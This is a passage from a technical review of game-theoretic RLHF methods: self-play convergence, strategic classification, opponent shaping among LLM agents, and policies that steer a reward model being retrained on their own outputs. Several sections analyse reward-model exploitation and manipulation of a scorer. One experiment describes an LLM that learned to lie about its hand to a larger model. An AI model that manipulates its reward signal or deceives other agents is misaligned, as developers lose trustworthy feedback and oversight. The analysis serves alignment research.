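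*RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) starts from SPPO, a self-play method based on multiplicative weights, and adds a penalty for moving away from the original model, which SPPO lacks. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) re-implements Direct Nash Optimization, whose theory guarantees convergence only for the mixture of all its policies.

The table gives each study's main comparison. The last two rows use AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a fixed opponent's, corrected for length. IPO and DPO train a policy directly on pairs of responses. Tiapkin and colleagues show that online IPO is equivalent to plain self-play.

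| Study | Model trained | Result | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Gemma-2B | After three rounds, 79.5% wins and 9.6% losses against the starting model | GPT-4o |
| Zhou and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Wins 56–58% against Online IPO, 53–56% against Nash-MD and 51–53% against magnetic preference optimisation | The preference model used in training |
| Tiapkin and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | Wins 56.3% against Online IPO and 53.4% against Online DPO | Gemma-3-27B |
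| Tang and colleagues | Mistral-7B; Llama-3-8B | 35.4% with the penalty, 28.5% without; 43.7% with, 38.8% without | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
| Tsai and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 45.3% after three rounds, 31.7% before training | AlpacaEval 2.0 with GPT-4o |

### Convergence or regularisation?

A method could win these comparisons because it gets closer to equilibrium, or because its extra penalty keeps the policy near text that the preference model scores accurately. The second effect would help even if preferences had no cycles. *Exploitability*, which is how much a newly trained best response can gain against the final policy, tests convergence directly, but none of the language-model experiments in the table measured it.

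The comparison by Tang and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of the penalty, but the penalty both regularises the policy and, in theory, makes its last iterate converge. They attribute the gains to regularisation. Without the penalty, Mistral-7B's score peaked in the third of nine rounds, and they suspect that the policy was exploiting errors in the preference model, which has only 0.4 billion parameters. Circling could also lower the score in later rounds. Comparing late and early checkpoints could distinguish the two explanations. If the policy is exploiting errors, late checkpoints should beat early ones according to the preference model but lose to them according to an independent judge. If it is circling, late checkpoints should lose to some earlier ones even according to the preference model.

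The ablation by Wang and colleagues has a similar problem. Gemma-2B did worse with a fixed anchor than with a moving one, which they take as support for the theory. But moving the anchor also lets the policy change more from the starting model, and that alone could raise its score.

Zhou and colleagues' comparison with Online IPO is better evidence for the look-ahead itself, since both methods aim at the equilibrium of a penalised game. The look-ahead won 56–58% of the time, but the preference model that picked the winners had also supplied the training signal. In their small simulations, Online IPO did about as well as the look-ahead when the penalty was strong, and the look-ahead's advantage was greatest at the weakest penalty they tried, 0.01. The theory predicts this pattern, because a strong penalty already stops the circling. It is uncertain whether the pattern carries over to language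 models, because the look-ahead failed with small networks in tests by Tiapkin and colleagues.

The results for Gemma-3-4B are harder to explain by convergence. Online DPO, which isn't designed to find the equilibrium of a preference game, diverged in the synthetic games, yet on the language model it beat Online IPO 52.8% of the time. Nash Prox beat both, which Tiapkin and colleagues attribute to the additional regularisation. They left Nash-MD and the look-ahead method out of this test because they estimated that each configuration would take about 1,000 GPU-hours.

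In the re-implementation by Tsai and colleagues, large gains came from components that have little to do with equilibrium. Removing GPT-4o's own answers from the training candidates lowered the score from 43.9% to 37.0%. Removing the replay of comparisons from earlier rounds lowered it from 44.9% to 35.0% in a matched pair of runs. The gain from replay resembles what people hope to get from an opponent pool, but the policy only reused old comparisons and did not compete against old checkpoints. Each configuration had only one run, and GPT-4o was both teacher and judge. The researchers also state that they did not test cyclic preferences or the mixture of policies that the theory covers.

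It isn't clear that the baselines in these studies were circling. Zhou and colleagues report non-transitive behaviour because magnetic preference optimisation beat Nash-MD directly but did worse than Nash-MD against the reference. Both methods beat the reference, so this isn't a cycle. The runs may also have been too short to show circling. In the cycle where each response beats the next two-thirds of the time, one full round of multiplicative weights with a penalty of 0.1 rotates the policy by about 44 degrees near the equilibrium, so a complete rotation takes about eight rounds. A three-round experiment would cover little more than a third of a rotation, and its scores could rise throughout.

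The evidence so far supports regularisation as a practical improvement, but the benefit of last-iterate convergence for language models remains mostly theoretical. A clean test would need prompts with known cyclic preferences, the same penalty and sampling budget for every method, enough rounds for the policies to cycle several times, and a new opponent trained against each final policy.

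## When does a learner gain by manipulating whatever scores it?

The remedies for circling do not prevent manipulation, because a run can settle on a policy that manipulates its scorer. Such a policy may be exploiting errors the scorer already has, or steering what the scorer will reward later. Developers could tell the two apart by freezing the scorer from the start, since only exploitation would then still raise the learner's reward.

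### Gaming a pass mark

A school might notice that children from homes with many books do well in class. If it starts to count books when admitting pupils, parents can buy books that nobody reads. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce a game between a *Jury* and a *Contestant*. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and the Contestant can then change the features that the rule uses, at a cost. The Jury wants to judge people correctly by their original features, while the Contestant wants to be accepted and keep that cost low.

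Suppose applicants are qualified if their true score is at least 10, a place is worth 1 to them, and each point of score inflation reduces their payoff by 0.5. If the pass mark is 10, everyone with a true score above 8 but below 10 inflates it to 10, because they lose less by doing so than the place is worth. Someone at exactly 8 would gain nothing, and Hardt and colleagues assume that such a person stays put. The school therefore admits unqualified people. A school that anticipates this sets the mark at 12, which only people with true scores above 10 will reach.

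Qualified people with true scores between 10 and 12 now have to spend to get a place. Someone with a true score of 11 spends 0.5 on a place that would have been free if nobody could inflate scores. If there are 100 applicants for each point of true score, 200 people inflate their scores and spend 100 in total, whether the mark is 10 or 12. All 200 are unqualified when the mark is 10, and all are qualified when it is 12.

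A school that only retrains can stop raising its mark before it reaches 12. At a mark of 10, the people who crowd at exactly 10 are unqualified, so the school raises the mark just enough to exclude them. A new crowd forms at the new mark, and the process repeats until the mark reaches 11. The crowd there has true scores from 9 to 11, and half of its members are qualified, so excluding it would no longer reduce errors. A mark of 11 is therefore performatively stable, even though 100 unqualified people get in, while the performatively optimal mark is 12.

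Finding the best rule is easy here because the cost is *separable*, meaning that each score has a fixed value and the cost of moving between two scores is the difference between their values. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for separable costs that comes arbitrarily close to the best achievable accuracy. For general costs, even finding a good approximation is NP-hard. Anagnostides and colleagues show that no algorithm can efficiently find even a local optimum, a rule that no small change improves, unless the complexity classes P and PLS are equal.

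### Gaming and improvement

Some responses to a scoring rule are what the scorer wants, as when a student raises an exam mark by learning the material rather than by cheating. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, study a scorer who sees only features, such as test and homework marks, not the effort behind them. They ask which rules lead people to put effort into real improvement.

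In their classroom example, studying raises both marks, cheating raises only the test mark, and copying raises only the homework mark. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 points to the one mark it affects. If the grade depends on the test alone, cheating earns 3 points an hour and studying earns 2. If the test and homework count equally, studying still earns 2, but cheating and copying each earn 1.5. Studying raises the grade fastest when the test's weight is between one third and two thirds.

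If an hour of studying adds only 1 point to each mark, no weights will encourage it. A student could gain 1.5 points on both marks by spending half the hour cheating and half copying, so any rule that rewards higher marks would favour dishonesty. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if people cannot improve their features by moving effort from desirable to undesirable activities, some weighted sum of the features induces the desired effort. Among rules that do not penalise higher feature values, a more complicated one is never necessary.

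*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the question to pass-or-fail rules and to people who do not fully know the rule or how the features affect one another.

The same test suggests when reweighting a reward model's criteria can help in fine-tuning. If flattery raises the score for tone and invented citations raise the score for evidence, but only a good answer raises both with little effort, a balanced score favours good answers. If a low-effort trick raises every criterion at least as much as quality does, developers need a new criterion, such as a check that the citations exist. The KL penalty does not solve this, because it also penalises moves towards better answers. The analogy is imperfect because Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that people find their best use of effort, whereas a policy can learn only from outputs that it samples.

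### Speed decides who leads

The school in the pass-mark example commits first, and applicants respond. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) argues that the side that adapts more slowly is the one that commits first. Suppose spammers change their emails once a week and a spam filter retrains every few hours. The current filter will soon change, so the spammers do best by choosing emails that get through after it has reacted. The paper also cites ride-hailing drivers who logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and then logged back on.

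Both the scorer and the people it scores can be better off when the scorer follows. In a one-dimensional version of the paper's regression example, each person has a feature with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome equals that feature plus noise. Each person wants a high prediction and can add up to 2 to the feature they report. The scorer predicts the outcome as $\theta$ times the reported feature.

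If the scorer leads, people add the full 2 whenever $\theta$ is positive. The scorer's best choice is $\theta = 0.2$, which raises each prediction by 0.4 and adds 0.4 to the scorer's loss. If people lead by adding $\mu$, the scorer responds with $\theta = 1/(1+\mu^2)$, so their predictions rise by $\mu/(1+\mu^2)$. The rise is largest at $\mu = 1$, because a larger shift makes the scorer discount the feature so heavily that the rise shrinks. There, $\theta$ is 0.5, people gain 0.5, and the scorer's extra loss is only 0.25.

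This example works only if the scorer cannot add a constant to its predictions, because a constant would cancel a shift that everyone shares. But Zrnic and colleagues give a logistic regression example, where only people with negative labels shift their features, and prove that neither side does worse when people lead. In simulations, both sides did strictly better when people led in some settings, and in others the order made no difference. In zero-sum games, following is never worse than leading, because the follower sees the other side's choice.

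Applicants must coordinate to lead, because one person's data barely affects the scorer. A policy that supplies all the retraining data for its reward model does not need to coordinate with others. Updating more slowly than the scorer is not enough to lead, however, because Zrnic and colleagues also assume that leaders judge each choice by their results after the scorer has reacted. A policy whose updates count only the current reward does not do this, no matter how rarely the reward model changes.

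### Playing against a learning algorithm

A player can also exploit the way an opponent learns. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) considers a player, called the optimiser, who knows the game and knows that the opponent is a no-regret learner. Over a long run, the optimiser can secure an average of almost its *Stackelberg value* per round, which is its payoff from committing first to the best mixture of actions. This value is at least as much as the optimiser earns in any Nash equilibrium.

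To secure this value, the optimiser plays the Stackelberg mixture in every round, adjusted slightly so that the desired response is strictly the learner's best. Any other response then lowers the learner's payoff by a fixed amount, so a learner whose average regret approaches zero can choose other responses only in a share of rounds that also approaches zero. The proof assumes that none of the learner's actions is redundant, meaning that no action can be replaced by a mixture of the others that always does at least as well.

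The optimiser can sometimes earn more by changing its behaviour partway through. The table adapts a game from the paper, with the optimiser's payoff listed first in each cell and the learner's second.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser's Stackelberg value is 0. If it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the optimiser loses 2. If it plays Bottom less often, no response by the learner gives the optimiser a positive average payoff.

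Suppose the learner always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far. For 500 rounds the optimiser plays Top, the learner plays Left, and the optimiser earns nothing. The learner's totals are then 50 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right. The optimiser now switches to Bottom. Left loses its lead after 50 rounds, but Middle needs 500 rounds to climb back to 0. The learner therefore plays Right for about 450 rounds, and the optimiser earns 900 in total, or 0.9 per round.

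The learner ends with no regret, because its total payoff is 0 and no fixed action would have earned more. But Middle would have earned 1 in each of the 450 rounds when it played Right. A *no-swap-regret* learner avoids this kind of mistake. On average over a long run, it could not gain by replacing every use of one action with another. Deng and colleagues prove that the optimiser's long-run average payoff against such a learner can't exceed its Stackelberg value. The same limit applies against any no-regret learner if the game is constant-sum or the learner has only two actions.

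Learners that allow larger gains are common. The proof covers *mean-based* learners, such as multiplicative weights, which nearly always choose an action whose total past payoff is close to the best. Deng and colleagues describe the best play against such a learner as a control problem, in which the optimiser's actions change the learner's totals, but they leave open how to solve it.

Two later papers show limits on what an optimiser can achieve in practice. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game with two no-regret learners in which the optimiser earns less than its usual Stackelberg value. With several learners, the optimiser can secure only a weaker version of that value, in which the learners may correlate their responses. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives a family of games in which discovering the Stackelberg strategy through play takes exponentially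 many rounds against a mean-based learner but only polynomially many against a no-swap-regret learner, even though the latter caps the optimiser's gain.

### Opponent shaping

Researchers have also built steering into the update rule, an approach they call *opponent shaping*. The best-known method is LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced. Let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be two players' expected returns and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ their parameters. An ordinary learner follows the gradient of its own return with the opponent's parameters held fixed. LOLA assumes that the opponent is about to take a gradient step of size $\eta$, and adds a term for player 1's influence on that step:

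$$\Delta\theta_1 = \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 \;+\; \delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1\big)^{\top}\, \nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2 .$$

In the second term, the factor $\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1$ measures how changes in the opponent's parameters affect player 1's return. The mixed derivative of $V_2$ measures how player 1's parameters change the direction of the opponent's step. Their product moves player 1 towards policies that make the opponent learn something useful to player 1.

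In the game $xy$, where $V_1 = xy$ and $V_2 = -xy$, the first factor is $x$ and the second is $-1$. Player 1's update becomes $\delta(y - \eta x)$, and player 2's becomes $\delta(-x - \eta y)$. The extra term pulls each player toward the equilibrium with strength $\eta$, as an anchor placed there would. In repeated matching pennies with exact gradients, Foerster and colleagues found that LOLA learners played the equilibrium with probability 98.8%, while ordinary learners never settled on it.

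*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) distinguishes shaping an opponent's step from anticipating it. An anticipating player responds to where the opponent will be after its next step, while a shaping player also tries to change that step. Both effects produce the same inward pull in the game $xy$, but shaping matters more in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of that game, both players choose to cooperate or defect, and defecting always earns more in that round. A player can make cooperation more rewarding for its partner to learn by cooperating only if the partner cooperated in the previous round.

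Foerster and colleagues used payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator got −3. Two ordinary learners averaged −1.98 per round. Two LOLA learners averaged −1.06, and in 81% of cases they learned *tit-for-tat*, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. In a separate comparison, a LOLA learner paired with an ordinary one averaged −1.28 and its partner averaged −1.54, so both did better than two ordinary learners.

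*Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) points out that LOLA can also push players away from an equilibrium, because its extra term need not be zero where the ordinary gradients are. *COLA* (2022) relates this to LOLA's assumption that the opponent is an ordinary learner, which is false when both players use LOLA. LOLA also needs the opponent's parameters, or an estimate of them, and second derivatives that are impractical to compute for a large language model.

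### Tests with language-model agents

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, avoided second derivatives by giving one learner a longer horizon. They trained pairs of Gemma-2-2b models on games with two actions per player. The ordinary learner updated after every episode of 20 rounds to raise its return for that episode. The *shaper* updated only after a trial of five episodes, to raise its return for the whole trial. Its prompt included a count of all earlier outcomes in the trial, but its objective had no term for the opponent's learning.

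The table gives average payoffs per round after training.

| Game | Payoffs | Two ordinary learners | Shaper, opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both cooperate: 3 each; both defect: 1 each; lone defector 4, partner 0 | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | Winner 1, loser −1 | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99, −0.99 |
| Chicken | Both swerve: 2 each; neither swerves: −5 each; lone swerver 1, other 3 | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98, 1.01 |
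| Stag hunt | Both hunt stag: 4 each; both hunt hare: 1 each; lone stag hunter 0, other 3 | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 |

The results for chicken and the stag hunt fit steering well. Each game has two pure-strategy equilibria, and the shaper consistently reached the one it preferred. In the stag hunt, that equilibrium was also better for the opponent. In a modified prisoner's dilemma that gave the shaper a payoff of 6 for mutual cooperation, the shaper led an opponent with ordinary payoffs to cooperate. The shaper averaged 5.88 and the opponent 2.86.

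The first two results in the table point more to weak learning by the opponent. A player who always defects in the prisoner's dilemma gets at least 1 per round whatever the other does, so an opponent that gets 0.10 is far from playing a best response. In matching pennies, no shaper can keep winning 0.99 per round against a learner with low regret, because the game is zero-sum. The ordinary learner in this game had a learning rate less than half the shaper's, so the shaper may have been exploiting a slow learner as well as steering it. Training a new shaper against a frozen opponent would show how much of the gain came from steering.

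Garcia Segura and colleagues also gave an ordinary learner a count of earlier outcomes in the current episode. It still averaged 1.00 in the prisoner's dilemma and about zero in matching pennies, so the extra information alone did not produce the effect. This learner lacked both the shaper's memory across episodes and its longer horizon, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them mattered more.

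In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used shaping to encourage cooperation in games that include negotiation. In their game Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each round. A private rock-paper-scissors hand determines who values each coin at 10 and who values it at 1. The players exchange messages and then state how many coins they want. If both ask for all ten, they get five each and their average payoff is 27.5. If they always give every coin to the player who values it more, the average is 50.

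Ordinary reinforcement learning led models from several families to ask for everything. The researchers then trained Qwen-2.5-7B with *Advantage Alignment*, a shaping method that needs no second derivatives. It adjusts the *advantage*, the amount by which an action's return exceeds a baseline. At step $t$, player 1's advantage $A^1_t$ becomes

$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A^1_k ,$$

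where $A^2_t$ is the other player's advantage, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\beta$ sets the strength. If recent rounds have gone well for player 1, the sum is positive and training reinforces actions that help the other player. If they have gone badly, it reinforces actions that hurt the other player. The result resembles tit-for-tat.

Models trained this way averaged 41.6 with each other. Against greedy models they scored 26.2 and the greedy models 30.0, whereas models trained only to maximise the joint reward scored 17.5 and their greedy opponents 50.6. When the researchers froze a model trained with Advantage Alignment and trained an ordinary learner against it, the learner came to cooperate. A policy can therefore shape what another model learns even after its own training has ended. However, two of eight runs with the method became greedy, and all three runs with another model,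 Olmo 3 7B, broke down into malformed text.

In another experiment, Piche and colleagues trained an ordinary learner against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model. Without being instructed to deceive, the learner sometimes falsely claimed to have the winning hand, for example by saying that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted the resulting proposals. Because the larger model never changed, the learner was exploiting it rather than steering it.

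### Steering without instructions

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ask when ordinary training leads a learner to change its own future data. They distinguish an incentive that exists from one that the learning algorithm responds to. A news recommender, for example, could become more accurate by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. If each update is based only on the current prediction, this incentive stays *hidden*. Changing the training procedure can reveal it, even if the reward stays the same.

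One test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action. Defecting adds 0.5 to the current reward but lowers the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The designers want the agent to consider only the current reward, so it passes by defecting. In a second test, a deliberately bad prediction now makes another target easier to predict later.

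Standard gradient methods passed both tests. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the agents often failed. Each agent's own updates still ignored the future, but agents that had cooperated earlier now had higher scores, so the selection step copied them.

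The agents sometimes failed even with selection after every step, so a longer horizon was not the only cause. Simple Q-learning, which estimates the reward of each action, also failed in three of five runs without any selection, cooperating 80–90% of the time. Since the agent seldom changed its action, most of its data on cooperation came from rounds that followed cooperation, where rewards were higher, and it attributed the benefit of the previous action to the current one.

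Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping*, which rotates learners through separate copies of the environment, so a learner that sacrifices reward to improve its environment leaves the benefit to the next learner. In both tests, this brought behaviour close to that under ordinary training, though with small populations and frequent selection the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had increased both accuracy and the drift in users' interests.

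Experiments by Garcia Segura and colleagues provide similar evidence for language models. When both models updated after every episode, they defected. When one model's return covered several of its opponent's updates, ordinary reward maximisation was enough to produce steering in at least some games. The researchers had to choose that longer horizon deliberately, so the experiments do not show that standard fine-tuning produces steering by accident.

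### Horizon, credit and a responsive scorer

A learner can steer its scorer only if the learner's outputs change the scorer. A policy can exploit a frozen judge's errors but can't change the judge. When a scorer retrains on outputs from many policies, each policy has only a weak effect on it.

The horizon must also be long enough for the response to make up for the reward lost in prompting it. In the prisoner's dilemma against a past self, cooperating gives up 0.5 now and returns 1 in the next round, so the learner gains only if it values the next reward at more than half of the current one. In the game against a learner that follows past totals, the optimiser earns nothing for the first 550 rounds, so training that measured success over 500 rounds would not favour manipulation.

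Finally, a learner gains by manipulating its scorer only if training credits its outputs for rewards that arrive after the scorer has changed. Most language-model fine-tuning treats each response as a separate episode with an immediate reward, so the usual gradient omits an output's effect on later rewards through the scorer. In iterative RLHF, for example, it omits the effect of the policy's outputs on the next reward model. If a task-setter's reward depends only on the solver's current success rate, the gradient likewise omits how its tasks change the solver and thus its later rewards.

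Selection can credit a policy for influencing its reward model even when the gradient does not. If developers train ten policies through several rounds of reward-model retraining and keep the one with the highest final score, they may select a policy because its earlier outputs made its reward model more lenient. Scoring all ten with a common judge that none of them influenced would remove that advantage. Developers could also adapt context swapping by scoring each policy with a reward model retrained on other policies' outputs. But policies that start from the same base model may develop the same habits, and could then shift one another's reward models in the same direction.

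## What happens when the reward model is retrained on the policy's outputs?

One round of iterative RLHF, in which developers keep retraining the reward model, has four steps:

1. The current policy writes responses to a set of prompts.
2. People, or a judge model standing in for them, compare pairs of responses and pick the better one.
3. The developers retrain the reward model to score the preferred responses higher, using the new comparisons alone or together with old ones.
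4. They train the policy against the updated reward model, usually with a KL penalty, and return to the first step.

Gauthier and colleagues cite reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google as examples of this practice. Those reports date from 2022 and 2023, so they are weak evidence of what frontier developers do now.

### Why a frozen reward model goes wrong

A reward model first learns from comparisons of the starting policy's outputs. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that collecting more of these comparisons may not help once the policy has changed. A reward model too simple to reproduce human preferences exactly must make some errors, and training keeps them small on the kinds of outputs that are common in its data. Unlimited data from the starting policy would therefore give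 the best reward model for that policy, which would differ from the best one for the current policy.

In an example with a two-dimensional task, a reward model with only four hidden units ranked the starting policy's outputs accurately, but its accuracy fell as the policy moved away from where it started. The true reward rose at first and then declined.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated retraining with a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters. Overoptimisation decreased with each round, though the gains began to level off after three. Restarting the policy from the base model in every round was the most robust choice because a restarted policy does not keep behaviour learned from earlier reward models, but it somewhat limited how far training could improve the policy. The gold-standard model's labels are correct by definition, so the simulation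 leaves out the mistakes that human raters make.

### The steering gradient

Retraining a reward model can fail even when the labels are accurate. Suppose the model scores an answer as $w$ times its length. A short answer has length 1 and is worth 1.0 to users, and a long one has length 3 and is worth 0.8. If $w$ is positive, long answers score higher, so the policy writes them. Retraining on long answers sets $w$ to about 0.27, which scores them correctly at 0.8 but scores short answers at 0.27. The policy therefore keeps writing long answers, and the policy and reward model are performatively stable.

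A policy that accounted for retraining would produce short answers, because they would earn 1.0 once the reward model had been fitted to them, compared with 0.8 for long answers.

Gauthier and colleagues work out what this anticipation adds to the gradient. Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters, $\mathcal{L}(\theta,\phi)$ the reward model's loss on that policy's outputs, and $\phi^*(\theta)$ the parameters that minimise this loss. The policy is the leader and the reward model the follower, so the leader's objective is $F(\theta) = J(\theta, \phi^*(\theta))$. By the chain rule,

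$$\nabla_\theta F \;=\; \nabla_\theta J \;+\; \Big(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_\phi J .$$

The first term is the usual policy gradient, which holds the reward model fixed. The second is the *steering term*. It multiplies the policy's effect on the retrained reward model by that model's effect on the policy's reward. Standard iterative RLHF uses only the first term.

If $\mathcal{L}$ is strongly convex in $\phi$, retraining has a single outcome, and the steering term becomes an extra reward for individual outputs. The derivation uses an *influence function*, a tool from statistics that measures how a fitted model's parameters shift when one training example gets slightly more weight:

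$$\mathcal{I}(x,y) = -H^{-1}\, \nabla_\phi \ell(x,y;\phi^*).$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to $\phi$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the reward model's score with respect to $\phi$, averaged over the policy's outputs. Following the full gradient is then the same as ordinary policy training with the reward

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y;\phi^*) + g^{\top}\mathcal{I}(x,y).$$

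An output earns extra reward if retraining on more outputs like it would raise the policy's average score.

Without this term, the policy can exploit the reward model's errors and retraining can fail to correct it, which Gauthier and colleagues call *alignment collapse*. They prove this for a simple case in which the reward model is linear and the policy finds its exact best response in every round. Retraining then rescales the reward model's weights but never changes their direction, so the policy moves along a single line. It settles where the reward model's score equals the true utility of the policy's output. With the constants of their toy experiment and a typical random start, that utility is about 3.9 out of 10, although the best point on the line reaches 6.0.

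They also write that feedback on low-quality, high-reward outputs "reinforces the very errors it exploits". That is misleading if the labels are accurate, because retraining then tends to correct the scores of the policy's outputs. In the length example, the remaining error is the low score for short answers, which the policy no longer writes. An appendix to the paper describes another possibility, in which the policy has moved to a new overrated region by the time retraining corrects the old one.

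### When foresight corrects and when it corrupts

Gauthier and colleagues argue that a foresighted policy corrects itself by avoiding outputs that the reward model overrates. But they also say that outputs which push the reward model towards overestimating their own reward receive a bonus. The formula shows when each statement holds. For a reward model trained with squared error on labels $u$, the extra reward is

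$$\big(u(x,y) - r(x,y)\big)\, s(x,y), \qquad s(x,y) = g^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\phi r(x,y).$$

The spillover factor $s$ measures how much the policy's average score rises when retraining raises the score of this output. When $s$ is positive, the term corrects errors relative to the labels by reducing the reward for an output that scores above its label and increasing it for one that scores below. The term favours a bad output if raters overvalue that output, or if $s$ is negative, meaning that lowering one output's score raises the others.

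A short derivation, which is not in the paper, shows how much depends on the labels. Suppose retraining runs to completion on the current policy's outputs, and the reward model can shift all its scores by a constant at no cost. At the minimum, no such shift can reduce the squared error, so the average score must equal the average label. The leader's objective becomes

$$F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\,[\,u(x,y)\,] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

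The policy is now optimising the labels directly, not the reward model's scores. Developers want this if the labels reflect true quality. But if raters prefer confident answers to correct ones, a policy that anticipates the retraining will favour confident answers even where the current reward model scores them lower than raters would.

The length example shows the benefit of retraining and two ways to lose it. The table gives the score each answer would get after the reward model is retrained on that answer.

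| Labels | Penalty on large $w$ | Short answer | Long answer | Foresighted choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | None | 1.00 | 0.80 | Short |
| Raters value long answers at 1.3 | None | 1.00 | 1.30 | Long |
| Accurate | $w^2$ added to the squared error | 0.50 | 0.72 | Long |

In the last row, the penalty cuts the short answer's score by half but the long answer's by only a tenth. The foresighted policy picks the worse answer because long answers can push the reward model's score up more easily. Accurate labels are therefore not enough to prevent this if the retrained scores are biased.

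Pairwise comparisons create a similar gap because they determine only the differences between scores. A foresighted policy could gain by steering towards a reward model that scores every response higher by the same amount, which would leave the rankings unchanged. Measuring each score relative to that of a fixed reference response would remove this gain.

### Tests of foresighted policy optimisation

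As a remedy, Gauthier and colleagues propose *foresighted policy optimisation* (FPO), which adds the steering reward to the policy's objective with a strength $\gamma$. Inverting $H$ is impractical for a large network, so their *relaxed* version accounts only for how training on an output would change that output's own score. For squared error, the correction is $-(r-u)\,\|\nabla_\phi r\|^2$. This always pulls towards the label, but it requires a label for every candidate output.

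The *lookahead* version needs no extra labels. It adds to the reward a multiple of $r_t - r_{t-1}$, the difference between two successive reward models, because retraining is expected to lower the scores of overrated outputs.

In the toy experiment, an action has 50 dimensions, but only three affect its true utility. Under standard training, the policy drifted along the other 47 and its utility fell, while relaxed FPO came close to the maximum. However, this comparison hardly tests foresight, because FPO's correction term contains the true utility, which standard training doesn't use. At the ideal action, $\|\nabla_\phi r\|^2$ is 12 and $\gamma$ is 0.1, so before the cost of the action, FPO's objective equals 1.2 times the true utility minus 0.2 times the reward model's score. The FPO policy was therefore mostly optimising the true utility directly.

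The same objection applies to a second experiment, which used a small neural network as the reward model and in which relaxed FPO again came close to the optimum. The researchers' tests of different reward models under standard training are more informative. Widening the reward model's two hidden layers from 32 to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse. Retraining on all past outputs also brought the policy close to the optimum, but using only the last 1 to 500 did not do so consistently. Collapse in this setting came largely from a reward model that was too small or retrained on too few past outputs, and developers can address both problems without foresight.

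The strong convexity assumption failed at all 81 checkpoints the researchers examined. The relaxed correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the correction that uses the inverted matrix, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956.

For the language-model test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B for 500 iterations. In each iteration, the policy generated eight short candidates and was trained on the one with the highest score, with or without a correction. Retraining changed only the reward model's final layer. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the answers the trained models gave to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions.

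| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

Relaxed FPO again had more information than standard training. It used the source of the preference labels to judge all eight candidates, while standard training used that source only to retrain the reward model. A fairer baseline would use those preferences directly to choose among the candidates.

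The source was also an odd measure of quality, because it was a frozen copy of the starting model and rated a response by how predictable the text was under that model. The relaxed correction therefore favoured text close to the starting model's own, much as a KL penalty would. This may explain the wins even if steering contributed nothing. Caution may also have helped, because the judge's instructions penalised confident falsehoods. For example, the relaxed FPO model declined to answer when asked what percentage of the brain people use.

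The lookahead result is better evidence for foresight because that version used no extra labels when choosing candidates. In 92.7% of cases, it correctly estimated whether the reward model was overrating a candidate. But the advantage over standard training was small. The reported p-value of 0.029 is one-sided (a two-sided test would give 0.057), and each method was trained only once.

With $\gamma = 1$, adding $r_t - r_{t-1}$ to the current score gives $2r_t - r_{t-1}$, the same extrapolation that the optimistic method uses to stop circling. This extrapolation can also cause circling if each retraining is a large step. In the length example, suppose $w$ falls from 1 to 0.27 after retraining on long answers. The extrapolated weight is −0.47, so the policy switches to short answers. Retraining on short answers returns $w$ to 1, which makes the extrapolated weight 1.73, and the policy switches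 back. The policy alternates forever, whereas standard training would have stayed with long answers.

### Reweighting old comparisons

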